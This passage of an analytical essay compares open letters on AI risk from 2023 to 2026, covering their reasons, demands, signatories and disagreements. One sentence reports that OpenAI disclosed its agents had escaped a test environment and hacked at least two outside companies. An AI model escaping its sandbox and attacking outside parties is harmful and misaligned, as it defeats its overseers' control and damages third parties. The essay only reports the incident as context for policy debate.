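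Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Fortune that longer statements could bury the main message and that "people might object to small details". Meyer, who wrote the Fortune article, took the more cynical view that the lack of detail had helped to attract people like Altman, because the statement made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do. Both explanations are plausible, but the centre had narrowed the reason and dropped the demand for a pause at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the list of names which change mattered more. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", which suggests that the demand was at least part of his objection.

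Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most respected researchers, signed in May but not in March. He was reluctant to criticise companies while he worked at Google, and he left between the two dates, so his signature may have had little to do with the wording.

Naming a single danger made the statement harder to misread. Mowshowitz, in *AI 14*, was pleased that major news outlets had focused squarely on extinction. But the argument about priorities continued. Emily Bender accused "AI bros" of shouting "Look a monster!" to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. Hendrycks replied, according to TIME, that societies could manage several risks at once and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms. FLI had given much the same answer about its own letter, which, unlike the statement, had mentioned propaganda and jobs.

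FLI's response to the statement is a more useful comparison, because the organisation was the same and only two months had passed. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023), it took extinction as the reason and recommended:

- international agreements like those on nuclear and biological weapons;
- an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency;
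- audits before large training runs, and official approval before developers deploy the most powerful systems;
- a ban on publishing the most powerful systems openly unless they meet strict requirements;
- a pause on systems that "significantly exceed the current state-of-the-art".

FLI had dropped watermarks, liability and institutions for economic disruption. It had added treaties and restrictions on open publication, and it did not give the pause a length. This fits the idea that the pause letter's wider reasons explain some of its measures. The comparison is not a perfect test, because FLI had published its fuller brief only weeks before and may have seen no need to repeat it. The approval process would also have covered more than extinction, because developers would have had to show that a system posed no undue risk to the wellbeing of individuals, communities or society.

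### Many reasons and one prohibition

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went back to giving a mixture of reasons but made a much more specific demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports it. A paragraph above the demand lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and human extinction.

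The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. FLI's press release, republished as *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Wozniak, along with the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The number of signatories later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

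Their published reasons differed at least as much as those of the 2023 signatories. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, objected to machines that nobody knew how to control. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained that companies wanted AI to "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and sell advertising. Companies could do all of this with obedient systems. In *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, Max Tegmark told The World that he did not want his young son to become economically obsolete, even if humanity survived. He called this "the key reason we've seen such a diverse set of signatories", and added that many faith leaders cared about human dignity.

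People with very different worries can agree on conditions for ending a ban. Requiring scientific consensus about control suits those who worry about alignment, while requiring public support suits those who mainly object to companies deciding for everyone. The pause letter raised both concerns, but FLI did not turn either into a condition for resuming training. FLI had more time in 2025 and could learn from the arguments over the first letter, so the haste of March 2023 may explain the omission better than differing motives do.

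Supporters agreed on the wording but not on what it required. In the press release, Tegmark said that experts wanted "to ban" superintelligence, while Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Bengio wanted systems that could not harm people "whether through misalignment or malicious use", a stricter test than whether their developers could control them.

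Setting conditions for ending a ban can also provoke objections. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected to a ban lasting until superintelligence was proved safe, because he did not see how existing research could continue under it. He said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had opposed ever building superintelligence. Mowshowitz, who reports the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, doubted that Ball would have done so. Most readers would probably see the conditions as a concession.

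Some people signed because events had changed their minds. In *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, a couple who fund AI research explain that they had held off on earlier appeals for a pause, hoping that laboratories would make more progress on alignment and that society would prepare. They signed the statement once capabilities had moved far ahead of both alignment and society's preparations. Their reasons for waiting had nothing to do with how broadly FLI had described the danger.

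### A narrow request from the laboratories' own staff

The signatories of the July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, gave a narrower reason and asked for much less. They worked at the companies building the most powerful systems, and warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

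The warning closely resembles the pause letter's line about systems that nobody can reliably control. The statement does not mention propaganda or jobs, although its phrase "emerging risks" could include almost anything. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that researchers were especially worried about misalignment combined with AI systems that build their own successors. Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

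Signatories still had different motives when the list of reasons was shorter. On the day of publication, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied a list of 1,134 signatories. Of these, 70 had left comments. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wrote about risks to labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment as well as safety. Her colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell wrote that nobody knew how to keep machines smarter than people under human control, and called building them "insane and suicidal". Luke Drago, of the company Thinking Machines, worried that many proposals for a pause would give too few people control of AI.

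They also disagreed about whether to slow down. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future, while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Both could sign because they were asking only for the ability to slow down. Laura Weidinger, Tyna Eloundou and Joseph Carlsmith also signed. FLI had cited their work in 2023, using Weidinger's for social harms, Eloundou's for effects on jobs and Carlsmith's for power-seeking AI.

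Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also signed. He said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for it. He had rejected the prohibition nine months earlier, so his signature is some evidence that the size of a demand affects who will support it, though his new job and the events of that summer could also explain the change.

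Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, a week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June. In March 2023, employees would have had to judge the danger of much weaker systems, so the number who signed in 2026 is weak evidence of how many would have supported the same request three years earlier.

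There is better evidence about who influenced the wording of the 2026 statement than of the 2023 letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's language, so at least one company had a say before its staff signed. Mowshowitz thought the drafters had kept it vague to attract signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, he praised them for not spelling out the full threat and called one phrase "maximally ambiguous on purpose". He supported the statement but did not draft it, so this is an informed guess. Still, the statement shows that a text with one main worry can be as vague as one with many if its drafters want people with different estimates of the danger to sign.

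Nate Soares disliked this vagueness. He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean problems like the recent hacking, while some signatories meant machines that could replace humanity. The pause letter's "loss of control of our civilization" is similarly ambiguous. But the Google engineer O'Callahan (2026) wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he had signed "for a very simple reason: I agree with the statement". Few of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed could have said that about the pause letter. O'Callahan is only one person, but a short text that asks for preparation is easier to agree with than a seven-paragraph letter that asks for a moratorium.

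### What FLI gained and lost by mixing its reasons

FLI's letter drew an unusually wide range of supporters. Its prominent signatories included the economist Daron Acemoglu, the chief executive of Getty Images, the president of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and Soares, who wanted to stop more powerful AI altogether. A letter about misaligned superintelligence might have attracted some of them, but it would probably have lost signatories like Stone and perhaps Marcus, who declined to sign the extinction statement.

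The letter also gained attention, judging by the number of news reports and angry replies, though Musk's name may have helped more than the variety of its arguments. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute listed what had happened since publication: the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings and the White House had called emergency meetings. This list is weak evidence of the letter's effect, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have worried politicians without the letter.

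The main problem was that nobody knew what should end the pause. FLI described its demand in three different ways within a few months. In the letter, it asked for a pause of at least six months. In the April brief, it said it had called for a pause "until they have protocols in place" to ensure that systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which could take far longer. In its response to the extinction statement, it recommended a pause with no length or ending condition. FLI also admitted in April that governments might not fully achieve its recommendations in six months, but said a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they started work on them.

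The confusion would have mattered more if the laboratories had agreed to stop. After six months, Bengio might have wanted to know whether governments had rules against political misuse, while Soares would have wanted evidence that somebody could control the next system. A laboratory could have satisfied one without satisfying the other. By contrast, in a September 2026 letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), state lawmakers who cited unsolved alignment wanted laboratories to coordinate until progress on alignment and safety had "demonstrably surpassed" their race to build more capable systems. That condition follows from the reason they gave, though it would be very hard to measure.

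Even signatories who back the same request can have different conditions in mind. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the July 2026 statement. That September he wrote that no laboratory had "solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Surraco would presumably also want protection for workers and democratic institutions. The July statement postponed this disagreement by asking for tools without deciding when to use them, but the pause letter could not postpone it because a pause has to end.

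The mixture also dissatisfied people at either end. Yudkowsky thought the letter understated the danger. A University of California researcher who had spent five or six years studying how to interpret language models told Murray that he had refused to sign because the letter did not focus enough on "concrete, real dangers and actionable plans". He worried that companies would use models in critical applications because the models seemed more reliable than they were. Barto and Alan Winfield had much the same worry but signed.

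Mowshowitz declined to sign the letter but was at first glad that it existed. By October 2025 he considered this a mistake, because opponents had for years used the letter as "a club with which to browbeat or mock" anyone who warned about advanced AI, pretending that such people must all have wanted a pause in 2023. He also thought it had weakened the extinction statement. These complaints are about the demand for an immediate pause, so FLI would have faced them even if it had given alignment as its only reason.
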